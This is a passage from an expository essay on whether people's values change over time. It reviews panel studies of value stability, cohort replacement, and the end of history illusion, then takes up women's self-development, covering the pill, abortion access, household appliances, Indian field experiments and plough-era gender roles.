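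The psychologist Shalom Schwartz later arranged ten broad values in a circle. Neighbouring values often favour the same action, while values on opposite sides often conflict. Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, give the example of an employee whose boss asks for something the employee objects to. Complying serves conformity and security but goes against self-direction. The ten values form four groups:

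| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and nature), benevolence | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |

In one of Schwartz's questionnaires, people rate each value as a guiding principle in their life, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). In another, they read short descriptions of people, such as a woman who likes surprises and wants an exciting life, and rate how similar each person is to themselves. Researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating from their answers, so each score measures how important a value is to them compared with their other values. This is fairly close to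 the weight they give one end against others.

The main limit of these surveys is that people rate how important something is to them but seldom say whether they want it for its own sake. Schwartz's list includes wealth, which most people presumably want largely for what it buys. A rating can also rise because something has become scarce. Someone who rates security higher after a burglary may care about safety as much as before but have less of it, like Hanson with his water. So a changed rating could reflect a change in values, beliefs or marginal value, and a rating could also stay the same because such changes cancel out.

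### Two kinds of stability

Suppose four friends rate security at 2, 3, 4 and 5, and ten years later at 3, 4, 5 and 6. Their average has risen by a point, which is a mean-level change, but their order is the same, so rank-order stability is perfect. If they had instead answered 5, 4, 3 and 2 the second time, the average would not have changed from the first time, but their order would have reversed.

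Real groups often show some of both. Bardi and colleagues surveyed 811 pupils, averaging 15 years old, at the start and end of a school year in Germany and neighbouring countries. On average, power, achievement and self-direction became more important to the pupils, and benevolence and universalism became less important. The correlations between pupils' first and second scores were still 0.58 to 0.68. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept their relative position, and 0 means that the first scores did not help predict the second.

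Part of any reshuffling is noise, because people misread questions or answer in a hurry. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu) cites an average correlation of 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. Few people's values probably change much in six weeks, so the first correlation falls short of 1 mostly because of noise. If the noise is the same on every occasion, the correlation between people's true positions over one to two years is about 0.56 ÷ 0.75, which is also 0.75. Bardi and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.90 over a month and 0.60 over two years, which give 0.67.

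These figures are rough and come from different samples. If scores follow a bell curve, either figure means that when we pick two people at random, the one who cared more about a value at the start will still care more about it a year or two later about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Dutch and German adults

Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed a panel of 10,860 Dutch people aged 25 to 70, surveyed between 2008 and 2019. They used items from Rokeach's list to measure seven of Schwartz's values. The average yearly changes within individuals, in standard deviations, were small:

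| Value | Change per year | Change over 11 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | +0.021 | +0.23 |
| Hedonism | +0.008 | +0.09 |
| Stimulation | −0.015 | −0.17 |
| Achievement | −0.015 | −0.17 |
| Benevolence, conformity, self-direction | no clear change | – |

A rise of 0.23 standard deviations would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 59th percentile. Dutch women rate universalism 0.31 standard deviations higher than Dutch men do, so the rise is about three quarters of that gap. However, the rise was only relative, because in the raw ratings men of average age rated universalism about the same over the years and lowered their ratings of the other six values.

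Individuals' values can change more than the averages do. Smallenbroek and Stanciu estimate that people's yearly trends in universalism had a standard deviation of 0.042, twice the average trend. If the trends follow a bell curve, about three people in ten were moving away from universalism. Someone whose trend was one standard deviation above the average would rise by about 0.7 in 11 years, a considerable change.

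Roughly half of all the variation in the Dutch ratings was between one person's answers at different times, which sounds like a lot of change. But steady individual trends accounted for only 1–2% of the total variation, so most of the rest was either noise or temporary. (The trends would probably account for more if everyone had stayed in the panel for 11 years. People answered 3.1 times on average, and many took part for only a few years.)

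Younger adults changed the most. They came to care relatively more about benevolence and conformity and less about stimulation and achievement. Among older people these changes levelled off or reversed. Smallenbroek and Stanciu suggest that people adjust their values to the roles they take on, such as partner, parent or carer.

Such effects of age are hard to tell from differences between generations. A person's age is the survey year minus their birth year, so no statistical method can separate the effects of all three without further assumptions. Leijen and colleagues had earlier analysed the same Dutch panel and attributed most differences between age groups to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute them mostly to age. The only generational difference both studies found clearly was that people born before the 1960s rated hedonism lower, and hedonism was measured by a single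 item, "a comfortable life".

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues) used two longer German panels. One followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, from an average age of 28. The other covered 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. In both panels, all four groups of values changed until about age 40. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important with age, while self-enhancement became less important.

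This is good evidence that what adults call important changes, but weaker evidence that their intrinsic values do. The general-population panel measured conservation by how important people found a happy partnership and having children, and self-enhancement partly by how important they found success in their job. A woman who rates children higher at 35 than at 21 may always have wanted a family eventually. A man may rate success at work lower after his last promotion because he has nothing left to gain.

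### Migration, parenthood and crises

If values respond to circumstances, people whose lives change more should change their values more. Bardi and colleagues tested this by surveying 135 Australians aged 18 to 67 twice, two years apart. They also asked about major events in between and scored each one by how much it was likely to disrupt a life, from 20 points for a change of schools to 100 for the death of a spouse.

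People with more points changed more, but the correlation was only 0.25, so life events accounted for about 6% of the differences in how much people changed. Age was even more weakly correlated with change, at −0.15. The number of points did not predict the direction of change. For example, people who had been through a lot tended to change their rating of tradition, but some rated it higher and others lower. Bardi and colleagues suggest that a shock may make some people more devout and lead others to give up their faith.

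In all four samples that Bardi and colleagues studied, changes tended to follow Schwartz's circle. When one value became more important to someone, the values next to it usually became a little more important too, and the opposite values became less important. This suggests that new circumstances could also indirectly affect how much someone values other ends. If a demanding career makes achievement matter more to someone, benevolence may come to matter less, even though being kind has not become any harder. Each person was surveyed only twice, though, so some of these changes may have been temporary.

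Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite studies that found that people's values changed after migration, raising children, the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. They excluded their own 2020 data because they could not separate the pandemic's effect from those of age and generation. In the years they analysed, each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with a fall of 0.011 standard deviations in universalism, about half of what people gained in a normal year.

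Some of these changes are probably responses to current conditions. Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova found that security became more important after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to its earlier level. Under the restored-costs test, that return is evidence against a change in values. Parenthood and migration rarely reverse, so they seldom allow the same test. People also choose many of their transitions. Someone who joins the police may already care about order, and their values may have been shifting that way before training began.

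The psychologists Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin proposed in 2011 that values can change automatically or through effort. For example, a new parent who looks out for hazards all day may automatically come to care more about safety, without thinking about the change. A migrant might change her values through effort, by arguing with new friends about what children owe their parents and gradually changing her mind. Bardi and Goodwin list five things that can change values: cues that bring a value to mind, adapting to new surroundings, identifying with a group, wanting to be consistent, and persuasion.

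The list is sensible, and both routes could turn a response to new conditions into a lasting end. But Bardi and Goodwin define value change as any change, even a temporary one, in someone's score on a values questionnaire. By that definition, the rise in security scores after the attacks and their return to normal both count as value changes.

### Change without anyone changing their mind

The effect of cohort replacement is easy to calculate. Suppose 2% of adults die each year and the same number of young people reach adulthood. If 80% of the newcomers hold a view and only 30% of those who die held it, support rises each year by

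0.02 × (80 − 30) = 1 percentage point.

After 20 years, support has risen by 20 points, although nobody has changed their mind. The rise slows as the people who die come from more supportive generations, and stops once support reaches 80%.

The formula also implies that replacement alone can raise support by at most 2 points a year, which would happen if every newcomer held the view and nobody who died did. If support rises faster, some people must have changed their minds (or many people moved in or out). American women's acceptance of premarital sex rose by 2 points a year between 1968 and 1983. Replacement alone could have produced that rise only if all the young women had accepted premarital sex and none of the old women had.

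Slower changes in public opinion could come from people changing their minds or from younger generations replacing older ones. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, mention that over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, dropped the question. Support fell by at most about 1.4 percentage points a year, which generational replacement could have caused if the generations disagreed strongly enough. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether it did.

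### How much attitude change lasts

Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 questions from the General Social Survey that the same people had answered three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two ideas of how people answer. If people have settled views, any change in an answer is an error or a passing mood, and their first and second answers are equally good guides to their third. If people update their views for good, the second answer is the better guide. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predicted the third answer from

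φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer

and estimated φ, which is 0.5 if views are completely settled and approaches 1 if changes last. For most questions it was between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all of these changes had been due to error or mood, about half of the 257 should have repeated their second answer in the third survey. Instead, 147 did, about 18 more than expected. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that less than 1% of the sample showed evidence of lasting change. The true number may be nearer 37 people, which is still under 2% of the sample, because 37 lasting changes plus half of the other 220 people would also give 147.

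Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on about 40% of the questions, and on most questions fewer than 1% of people permanently changed their answers. Where they found a difference by age, people under 30 usually changed more. These results fit Inglehart's view that early life matters most in forming values. But if a different 1% of people permanently changed their minds about something every two years, about a fifth would have done so after 40 years.

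All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions. Support for legalising marijuana also grew in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that growth mainly to cohort replacement. Changes in churchgoing and party membership tended to last as well, perhaps because people make friends at church who then expect to see them there. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ, but largely because a new president took office between two of the surveys, so people were judging a different president.

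Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that if everyone moves in the same direction by the same amount, the model absorbs the movement into a constant and φ does not change. The method would therefore miss a slow, shared trend like the Dutch rise in universalism. Four years is also a short time in which to observe people becoming parents or changing careers. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels to reconcile the stability found in short panels with growing evidence of change after such transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change, when they should ask how much.

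The American and Dutch results also seem to conflict about generations. Kiley and Vaisey think much cultural change comes from younger generations replacing older ones, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu found few differences between generations. This may be because the American questions were mostly about particular issues and the Dutch ones about broad values. Two generations can give equality the same high rating but disagree about whether it requires gay marriage. Part of what looks like a change in a society's values may therefore be a change in what people think their values require.

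### Expecting to stay the same

People may also overestimate how stable their own values are. *The end of history illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The paper compared the predictions of 28-year-olds, for example, with the reports of 38-year-olds, since both cover the decade between those ages. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported. Quoidbach and colleagues think people believe they have finally become who they will always be.

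The Psychologist objected that the researchers had not followed anyone up to compare predictions with what happened. The 38-year-olds may have exaggerated how different they used to be. Research by Oleg Urminsky at the University of Chicago, which compared predicted, recalled and actual change, suggests otherwise, because people underestimated how much they had changed as well as how much they would change. But noise makes "actual" change look larger than it is, since even a person who has not changed will answer two questionnaires a few years apart somewhat differently.

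The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more basic problem. Suppose a hundred people rate tradition at 4, and in ten years half of them will rate it at 5 and half at 3, but nobody can know which half they will be in. The best prediction for each of them is 4, which means no change. Ten years later, all of them will correctly report a change of one point. In general, if c is someone's rating now and X their rating in ten years, then

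|E(X) − c| ≤ E|X − c|

where E stands for the average over everything that could happen. The left side is the change in the person's best guess, and the right side is the average size of the change. The gap that Quoidbach and colleagues found could therefore appear even if everyone predicted perfectly sensibly.

A column by David Berreby describes a related argument of Ellenberg's. Someone can expect to change a lot and still answer "no" when asked whether their taste in music will change, then their taste in food, and so on, because each particular change is unlikely. Both arguments show that the size of a predicted change is a poor measure of how much change someone expects, and that asking for a range of ratings they might give in ten years would be better. They don't show that people foresee their changes well.

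In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad and colleagues (2021) examined both the direction and size of the changes people perceive in their values. In four studies, 934 people rated the importance of their values in the past, present and future, and on average they expected some of them to change. The first study may have encouraged this by placing the three ratings side by side. Younger participants' answers did not show the usual trade-offs between opposing values, so these participants may have underestimated how far caring more about one thing would mean caring less about another.

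## Women's self-development as a test case

Ratings of broad values, like Schwartz's, change slowly, but American opinion about what women should do with their lives changed a great deal within one lifetime. In 1936 fewer than one American in five approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. By 1998 about four in five did. In the same decades, contraception, household machines and office jobs made it much easier for women to study, earn a living and decide when to have children. If people's ends change with their means, we should be able to see that here.

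Women's self-development means women developing their own abilities and directing their own lives. Paid work is often a means to it but can also get in the way, as when a woman cleans offices every night to pay the rent. Most of the evidence is about work, marriage and education, so it is only indirect evidence about self-development.

### Writers who valued it early

Some people valued women's self-development long before most women had the means to pursue it. When Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1792, no English university admitted women. Much of her argument is instrumental, since she promises that educated women will be better mothers and more sensible companions. But she also thinks a person's first ambition should be "to obtain a character as a human being, regardless of the distinction of sex". Such a character would be worth having even for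 a woman with no husband or children.

John Stuart Mill separates the two kinds of reason more clearly in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). In the last chapter he first lists benefits to everyone else, such as a doubled supply of talent, and then argues that women themselves would gain a life of rational freedom instead of subjection to another person's will. He valued this freedom even though he expected most wives to choose running a household as their occupation, much as a man chooses a profession.

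In "Solitude of Self", a speech to a committee of the US Congress in 1892, Elizabeth Cady Stanton asked her listeners to imagine a woman alone, like Robinson Crusoe, before they thought of her as anyone's wife or mother. This is a little like Moore's isolation test, applied to a person. Her reasons are mixed too. She says women need education partly because they may have to face danger, widowhood and old age alone, which makes self-development a means of coping. But she also claims self-development for each woman simply as an individual.

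Betty Friedan sent a questionnaire to her former classmates at Smith College in 1957, and *The Feminine Mystique* (1963) grew out of their replies. She described suburban housewives who had comfortable homes and healthy children but felt a dissatisfaction they struggled to name. Friedan thought they needed to grow and use their abilities, and that magazines and experts had persuaded them that a normal woman wouldn't want to. If she was right, these women already had the end and lacked only the belief that they could respectably pursue it. (The writer bell hooks later objected that Friedan had described well-off white housewives, while many poorer and Black women already had jobs and found little fulfilment in them.)

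These texts show that some people valued women's self-development for its own sake before the contraceptive pill and washing machines existed. They don't show that most women did, and the writers had unusual means. Wollstonecraft lived by her writing, and Stanton came from a wealthy family and had a housekeeper. It is still possible that people tend to come to value self-development once they personally have some way of pursuing it.

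### What the polls measured

The 1936 figure comes from a Gallup question about married women earning money, which the General Social Survey later repeated. Approval rose from 18% in 1936 to about 65% in 1972 and about 80% in 1998, an average of about one percentage point a year. Cohort replacement alone could have produced that rise if the generations disagreed strongly enough.

Another question from the General Social Survey shows faster change. In 1977 about two thirds of Americans agreed that it is much better for everyone if the man achieves outside the home and the woman looks after the home and family. By 1994 only about a third did, a fall of nearly 2 points a year, which replacement alone could cause only if the generations disagreed almost completely. Many adults must have changed their minds. Agreement then hardly moved until the late 2000s, and by 2018 it was about a quarter.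 (Since 2021 many people have answered the survey online instead of to an interviewer, which makes the latest figures harder to compare.)

It is less clear what they changed their minds about. In 1936 jobs were scarce, and many people thought that a wife with an employed husband was taking a job from a man with a family to feed. Someone could have disapproved for that reason and then approved in the prosperous 1960s without any change in their ends. But the shortage of jobs does not explain why, in 1937, only about a third of Americans told Gallup that they would vote for a woman as president if she was qualified in every other respect. Those who said no may have believed that women would govern badly, or that governing was not a woman's place.

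Both work questions also ask about wives in general, so a respondent's answer doesn't show whether she cares about developing her own abilities. The General Social Survey has asked a better question for this purpose since 1973, which is whether people would keep working if they had enough money to live comfortably for the rest of their lives. About seven in ten usually say they would. However, the survey only asked this of people who had jobs or were looking for them, so we can't infer from their answers what housewives of the 1930s would have said.

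### From jobs to careers

Claudia Goldin (2006), in *The Quiet Revolution That Transformed Women's Employment, Education, and Family*, argues that the most important change came after married women had started working outside the home in large numbers. Most who worked in the 1950s and 1960s had jobs that they fitted around their families and often had not planned for. From the 1970s, young women prepared for careers. Goldin describes changes in their horizon (whether they expected to work for most of their lives), their identity (whether they saw their occupation as part of who they were), and how couples made decisions.

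These changes differ in kind. A longer horizon is a change in belief. In 1968 only about a third of young American women expected to be in paid work at 35, while by about 1980 roughly 80% did. Far more of the women surveyed in 1968 were working at 35 than had expected to be. They seem to have judged their future by their mothers' lives. If a couple decides together where to live because both partners now earn a good salary, they are mostly responding to what each would give up by moving.

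The change in identity is the most likely to be a change in values. A woman who sees herself as a lawyer, and would feel a loss if she had to earn the same money another way, shows Kubala's sign that law is more than a means for her. But Goldin's evidence for this change is indirect. It includes women marrying later and keeping their surnames. Women may also have kept their names because they had already published or built a practice under them, and changing them could have hurt their careers.

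### The pill and legal abortion

American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960. By 1965, 41% of married women under 30 who used contraception were taking it. Most young single women had to wait, because before the late 1960s no state let doctors prescribe it to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent, and people were usually minors until 21. Goldin and Katz (2002) argue in *The Power of the Pill* that when states relaxed these rules, it became much easier for women to train for a profession. Before that, a woman starting a long course either gave up sex or risked a pregnancy that would end her studies.

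In their model, each woman would gain a certain amount from a career, and delaying marriage to pursue one brings a loss that is the same for everyone. She chooses the career if the gain is larger than the loss. Suppose women's gains are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the loss from waiting is 9. Then 10% of women choose careers. If the pill reduces the loss to 7, the share rises to 30%, although no woman's gain from a career has changed. The pill can also affect women who never take it. When more people marry late, a woman who finishes her training at 27 has more single men to choose from. But women who still prefer to marry early may be worse off, because the career women who once put men off by making them wait are now more attractive as partners.

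To test this, Goldin and Katz compared over 60,000 college graduates from states that relaxed their laws at different times. Access to contraception by age 18 lowered the share who married before 23 by about 2.1 percentage points, and access to the pill by age 17 lowered it by about 3.2. The share fell by 8.7 points between women born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s, so these effects would explain 24–37% of the fall.

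For careers, they compared women born in different years across the whole country. They estimate that the pill could explain 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points of a 1.7-point rise, between 1970 and 1990, in the share of college-educated women working as lawyers, doctors, dentists or vets. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on marriage, because women with better access to the pill also grew up with a stronger feminist movement and, from the early 1970s, more serious enforcement of the laws against sex discrimination.

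The economist Caitlin Myers disputes the pill's effect on marriage. Myers (2012), in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, went back to the statutes, court rulings and newspaper reports, and dated young women's access to the pill differently from Goldin and Katz in 27 states. She also distinguished places where abortion was illegal, where it was legal but minors needed their parents' consent, and where minors could consent for themselves. With these corrections, access to the pill had little or no effect on whether women married or gave birth young. Legal abortion had a large one:

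| Change in the share of women before age 19 | Abortion legal, parents must consent | Abortion legal, minors can consent |
|---|---|---|
| Gave birth | −2.8 points | −5.0 points |
| Married | −4.1 points | −5.5 points |
| Married less than 8 months before a birth | −3.2 points | −5.6 points |

Myers suggests that teenagers with access to the pill were less likely to become pregnant when they had sex, but that more of them had sex, so the number of pregnancies hardly changed. (The simple model of parental shame gives a similar result.) *The Power of Abortion Policy* (Myers 2017) likewise concludes that the pill fuelled the sexual revolution, while abortion allowed many women to delay marriage and motherhood.

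The two sides were partly studying different people. Goldin and Katz looked at graduates and marriage before 23, while the table covers women of every level of education and marriage before 19. The pill could have done little to prevent teenage marriages and still have helped a 22-year-old apply to medical school. But Deneault (2024), in *Power of the Pill?*, used Myers's dates to study education and found no reliable effect. Older statistical methods suggested that early access to birth control increased the share of women who completed college, but the effect disappeared with newer methods designed for laws that take effect at different times. She also found no consistent evidence that early access led women to choose subjects dominated by men. States that legalised abortion early were already following different trends, so the effects of legalisation on education are unclear too. She says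 that an effect remains possible, and she did not test whether women became doctors or lawyers.

Who is right matters little for the question of ends, because both the pill and legal abortion make it easier to postpone a family. A woman who goes to law school because of either is responding to a change in means rather than ends. The same may be true of the change in how many children students wanted. In 1963, 80% of non-Catholic women at American colleges wanted three or more. By 1973 only 29% did, and almost 10% wanted none. Goldin and Katz treat these numbers as reflecting the trade-offs women were willing to make between family and career. They may well be right, but testing this would require asking each group how many children they would want if having them made no difference to their work.

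Comparisons between states also can't detect a change in values that happens everywhere at once. If every young woman in the country had come to care more about her own development in 1970, Goldin and Katz's method would have attributed the change to differences between birth years, not to the pill. They call feminism the hardest of the rival explanations to assess. They have a good argument that it did not drive the change in the laws, since the first states to give minors access included Georgia, Mississippi and Arkansas as well as California. But feminism could still explain much of the fall in early marriage that the pill does not explain.

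In 2022 the US Supreme Court again allowed states to ban abortion, which brought back some of the old difficulty of postponing marriage. If women in those states began marrying as young as their grandmothers did, that would favour the explanation that women had postponed marriage because it became easier, rather than because their values changed. If they kept postponing marriage, the result would be harder to interpret, because they can still get the pill and many can travel for an abortion.

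### Household appliances

In 1900 a housewife might carry water to the stove, heat it, scrub the clothes on a board and iron them with flatirons heated on the stove. Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005), in *Engines of Liberation*, describe a study from the 1940s in which a farmer's wife, Mrs Verett, took about 4 hours to wash a load of laundry by hand and 4.5 hours to iron it. With electrical equipment, the washing took her 41 minutes and the ironing 1 hour 45 minutes. They argue that such machines freed married women to take jobs.

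In their model, a couple's utility at any time is

μ·ln(bought goods) + ν·ln(home-made goods) + (1 − μ − ν)·ln(leisure)

and the weights never change. A simplified example shows why less housework can send a woman out to work. Suppose husband and wife have 100 usable hours a week each, a job takes 40 hours, he always works, and she would earn 60% of what he does. They give money and leisure equal weight, spend all they earn, and already own any machines they use. Her wages raise their income by a factor of 1.6, which adds ln 1.6 = 0.47 to the money term. Her job also costs them leisure.

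| Housework a week | Leisure if she stays at home | Leisure if she takes a job | Loss in the leisure term | Gain in the money term | Does she take the job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 hours | 102 hours | 62 hours | 0.50 | 0.47 | No |
| 18 hours | 142 hours | 102 hours | 0.33 | 0.47 | Yes |

If she earned only 50% of his pay, the gain would be 0.41 and both decisions would be the same. So without the machines, this woman would not take a job even if her relative pay rose from 50% to 60%, roughly the rise in the United States between 1890 and 1970.

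In the full model, women's participation in paid work rises by 51 percentage points over the century. Cheaper appliances alone produce 28 points and the narrower pay gap alone produces 10. The other 13 come from the two together, because women respond more to better pay when they have less to do at home.

The main dispute is over how much time the machines saved. Greenwood and colleagues use the economist Stanley Lebergott's figures for weekly housework in the average household, which fell from 58 hours in 1900 to 18 in 1975. In *Fruits of liberation*, published by Ideas for India, the economists Bose, Jain and Walker cite an estimate that working-age women's housework fell by less than four hours a week between 1920 and 1970. Friedan had noticed something similar, and gave a chapter of her book to the idea that housework expands to fill the time available. If people buy a washing machine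 and then start changing their shirts every day, the machine saves them little time.

But this is weaker evidence against the appliance thesis than it seems. A housewife with a washing machine may spend a free afternoon washing the curtains, but the same machine would let her keep the family in clean clothes if she took a job. Her decision about whether to take one depends on the minimum housework she would have to do, which average hours of housework don't measure.

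Bose, Jain and Walker think that causation mostly ran the other way, from women's employment to appliance ownership. During the Second World War, factories making war supplies hired many women, and women's employment rose more in the counties that got these factories. Households in those counties later owned more refrigerators and washing machines. A rise of about 6 percentage points in women's employment went with a rise of about 7 points in ownership. Women with jobs had more money and less time, so they had more reason to buy machines. But *The effect of household appliances on female labor force participation* (2010), which used individual records from the 1960 and 1970 censuses, found evidence that appliances helped married women into work, so both effects could be real.

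None of this is evidence that women's ends stayed the same. Greenwood and colleagues show that women's employment could rise greatly without a change in tastes, but they assumed fixed tastes and accept that changing norms may also have played a part. The war came closer to testing whether women would return to their earlier choices when earlier conditions returned, since many of the special opportunities ended with it. Goldin had found earlier, from work histories collected in 1944 and 1951, that roughly half of the women who took jobs during the war had left work by 1950. If they had left freely, this would suggest that they were responding to changed opportunities, but employers dismissed many of them to make room for returning soldiers.

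### Learning what work would cost

About 2% of white married women in the United States worked for pay in 1880, compared with over 70% of those aged 25 to 44 by 2000. The rise was slow at first, then fast, then slow again. In *Cultural Change as Learning* (2013), Raquel Fernández attributes this S-shaped curve to changes in belief. Women do not know how working will affect their lives in the long run, for instance their marriages or their children's welfare. They learn partly from their own families and partly from seeing how many women in the previous generation worked.

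How much they can learn depends on how many women are close to undecided. In a much simpler version than hers, each woman gets a private hint about the cost, and the hints are more encouraging on average if the cost really is low. She takes a job if her hint is encouraging enough to outweigh what people already believe.

| What people already believe | Share who work if the cost is high | Share who work if the cost is low | Difference |
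|---|---|---|---|
| Work is almost certainly harmful | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2 points |
| Nobody is sure | 31% | 69% | 38 points |
| Work is almost certainly harmless | 97.7% | 99.9% | 2 points |

(The hints follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 if the cost is high or 1 if it is low. Women work if their hint is above 3, 0.5 or −2 in the three rows.)

In 1880, when almost everyone thought that work was harmful, few women worked, whether or not it really was. A daughter could not tell whether the number of working women she saw reflected a true rate of 2.3% or the effect of a bad year or a local mill, so beliefs changed slowly. Once people were unsure, she could learn a great deal from the number of working women, and beliefs changed fast. When nearly everyone agrees again, people have little left to learn from it.

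There is some direct evidence that beliefs of this kind changed. In 1977, about half of Americans agreed that a working mother can have just as warm and secure a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home. By 2016, about three quarters did. This is a factual belief, and many women who always put their children first may have taken jobs once they stopped thinking that working would hurt the children.

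But an S-shaped curve is weak evidence for learning. New values would follow the same curve if people picked them up from one another, because they would spread slowly while few people held them and quickly once many did. The cost in Fernández's model also includes whatever women dislike about working, so someone could describe much of what they learn as a change in taste. As Adams and colleagues showed for prices, choices alone often fit either description. People also sometimes adjust their beliefs to suit what they want. For example, a woman who has come to love her work has a motive to believe that it doesn't harm her children.

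### Recruiters, bank accounts and classroom discussions

Women's employment in India fell for long periods after the 1980s despite rapid economic growth, so growth doesn't automatically bring women into paid work. Economists have also run experiments in India that change one factor at a time, which is impossible with American history.

Robert Jensen (2012) arranged for recruiters to visit randomly chosen villages around Delhi for three years. They told young women about jobs in call centres and other office services and helped them apply. Women aged 15 to 21 in these villages were 5 to 6 percentage points less likely to marry or have a child in that period than women of the same age in similar villages without recruiters. More of them took jobs or continued their education. They also said they wanted about 0.35 fewer children and hoped to work for more of their lives.

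The best explanation of the women's behaviour is that the recruiters made jobs easier to get and changed the women's beliefs by showing that the jobs existed. Wanting fewer children looks more like a change in ends, but children had also become more expensive for women who could now earn a good wage, as they had for the American students in 1973. Jensen measured these wishes at the end of the three years. Finding out whether the women's ends had changed would require measuring the wishes again long after the recruiters left, preferably in villages where the jobs had also disappeared.

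Field and colleagues (2021) studied the effects of giving women control over their wages. In Madhya Pradesh, a public programme paid women's wages into an account that usually belonged to the male head of the household. With the government's help, the researchers gave women their own accounts. In some randomly chosen villages, women also had their wages paid into these accounts and learned how to use them. These women worked more than women given only an account, both in the public programme and for private employers. A few years later, they were also more accepting of women working, and their husbands thought other people would judge a man less harshly for having a wife who worked. The effects were largest in households where women had worked least and norms against women working were strongest.

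This is some of the better evidence that a change in means can lead to a change in attitudes. More control over wages came first, then more work, then greater acceptance, which is the order one would expect if a means gradually becomes an end. The husbands' answers, though, describe their beliefs about what the neighbours think. Such beliefs can matter a lot. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young married men they surveyed in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers corrected this mistake, more of the men's wives applied for jobs. The women in Madhya Pradesh may have come to value work, or they may have favoured it all along and found that it was now safe to say so.

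Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2022) did the reverse and tried to change attitudes without changing means such as jobs, the cost of college or access to washing machines. In half of the 314 schools in their experiment in the state of Haryana, boys and girls in early adolescence discussed gender equality in class every few weeks for over two years. Pupils' attitudes became more favourable to equality by 0.18 standard deviations, equivalent to changing about 16% of the answers that had opposed it. The difference remained two years after the classes ended. Pupils also reported treating boys and girls more equally, for instance in sharing housework.

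Changed incentives cannot easily explain this result, because the pupils' incentives were the same as before. The result also shows that attitudes can change without new means, but it doesn't settle whether the pupils' ends changed. A boy who learns that girls do as well as boys at science may drop an objection to his sister's education without caring about her any more than before. Pupils may also have learned which answers the adults wanted, though the researchers measured how eager each pupil was to make a good impression and did not find that this explained the effect. There was only weak evidence of change when pupils had to do something, such as sign a petition, and no clear change in the girls' own aspirations, which were already high. So the classes seem to have changed what pupils thought girls should be allowed to do more than what girls wanted for themselves.

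### Gender roles that outlasted the plough

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, found that past conditions affect values long after they have gone, so values don't simply follow present conditions. They tested the Danish economist Ester Boserup's idea that societies that farmed with ploughs came to see the home as a woman's natural place, and kept this view after most people had left farming. Ploughing takes a lot of arm and back strength and is hard to combine with looking after small children, so men did most of the farming in these societies, while women did much more of it where people used hoes.

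Alesina and colleagues combined modern data with records of how over a thousand ethnic groups traditionally farmed. In countries whose people mostly descend from plough users, fewer women work, own firms or sit in parliament, and more people say that men should have priority when jobs are scarce. Because societies with unequal roles for men and women may have been quicker to adopt the plough, the researchers also compared places by whether their land suited wheat and barley or crops that benefit much less from ploughing, such as millet and root crops. They found the same pattern.

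The most useful comparison for testing whether ends change is between children of immigrants. American-born women whose parents came from plough societies are less likely to work than those whose parents came from hoe societies, though both groups live under the same laws and can buy the same machines. Present prices can't easily explain the difference. Their families must have passed something on, and it has outlasted the conditions that produced it, as Allport thought motives could. It is harder to say whether they passed on a value, such as that a good wife stays at home, or a belief, such as that children suffer if she doesn't.

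Gender roles can differ between peoples for centuries after the plough and still change as fast as American opinion did after 1936. This is the difference between rank-order stability and mean-level change, applied to whole peoples. Suppose 45% of women from hoe societies work and 30% of women from plough societies do, and a few decades later the figures are 75% and 60%. Both have risen by 30 points, and the gap is still 15 points. The plough study is therefore good evidence against the view that attitudes depend only on current conditions, but it does not show that new means have no effect on them.

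### Hakim's three kinds of women

In *Lifestyle Preferences as Determinants of Women's Differentiated Labor Market Careers*, the British sociologist Catherine Hakim argues that new means have mainly revealed what women already wanted. Modern contraception, equal opportunity laws and the growth of white-collar and part-time jobs have given women in rich countries "genuine choices for the first time in history", and they choose differently from one another. In Hakim's account, about 20% of women are home-centred and prefer not to work unless they have to, while about 20% are work-centred and often have no children. The remaining 60%, whom she calls adaptive, want to combine work and family without giving either absolute priority. Her evidence includes a 1999 national survey in Britain in which these preferences strongly predicted how many children women had and what work they did.

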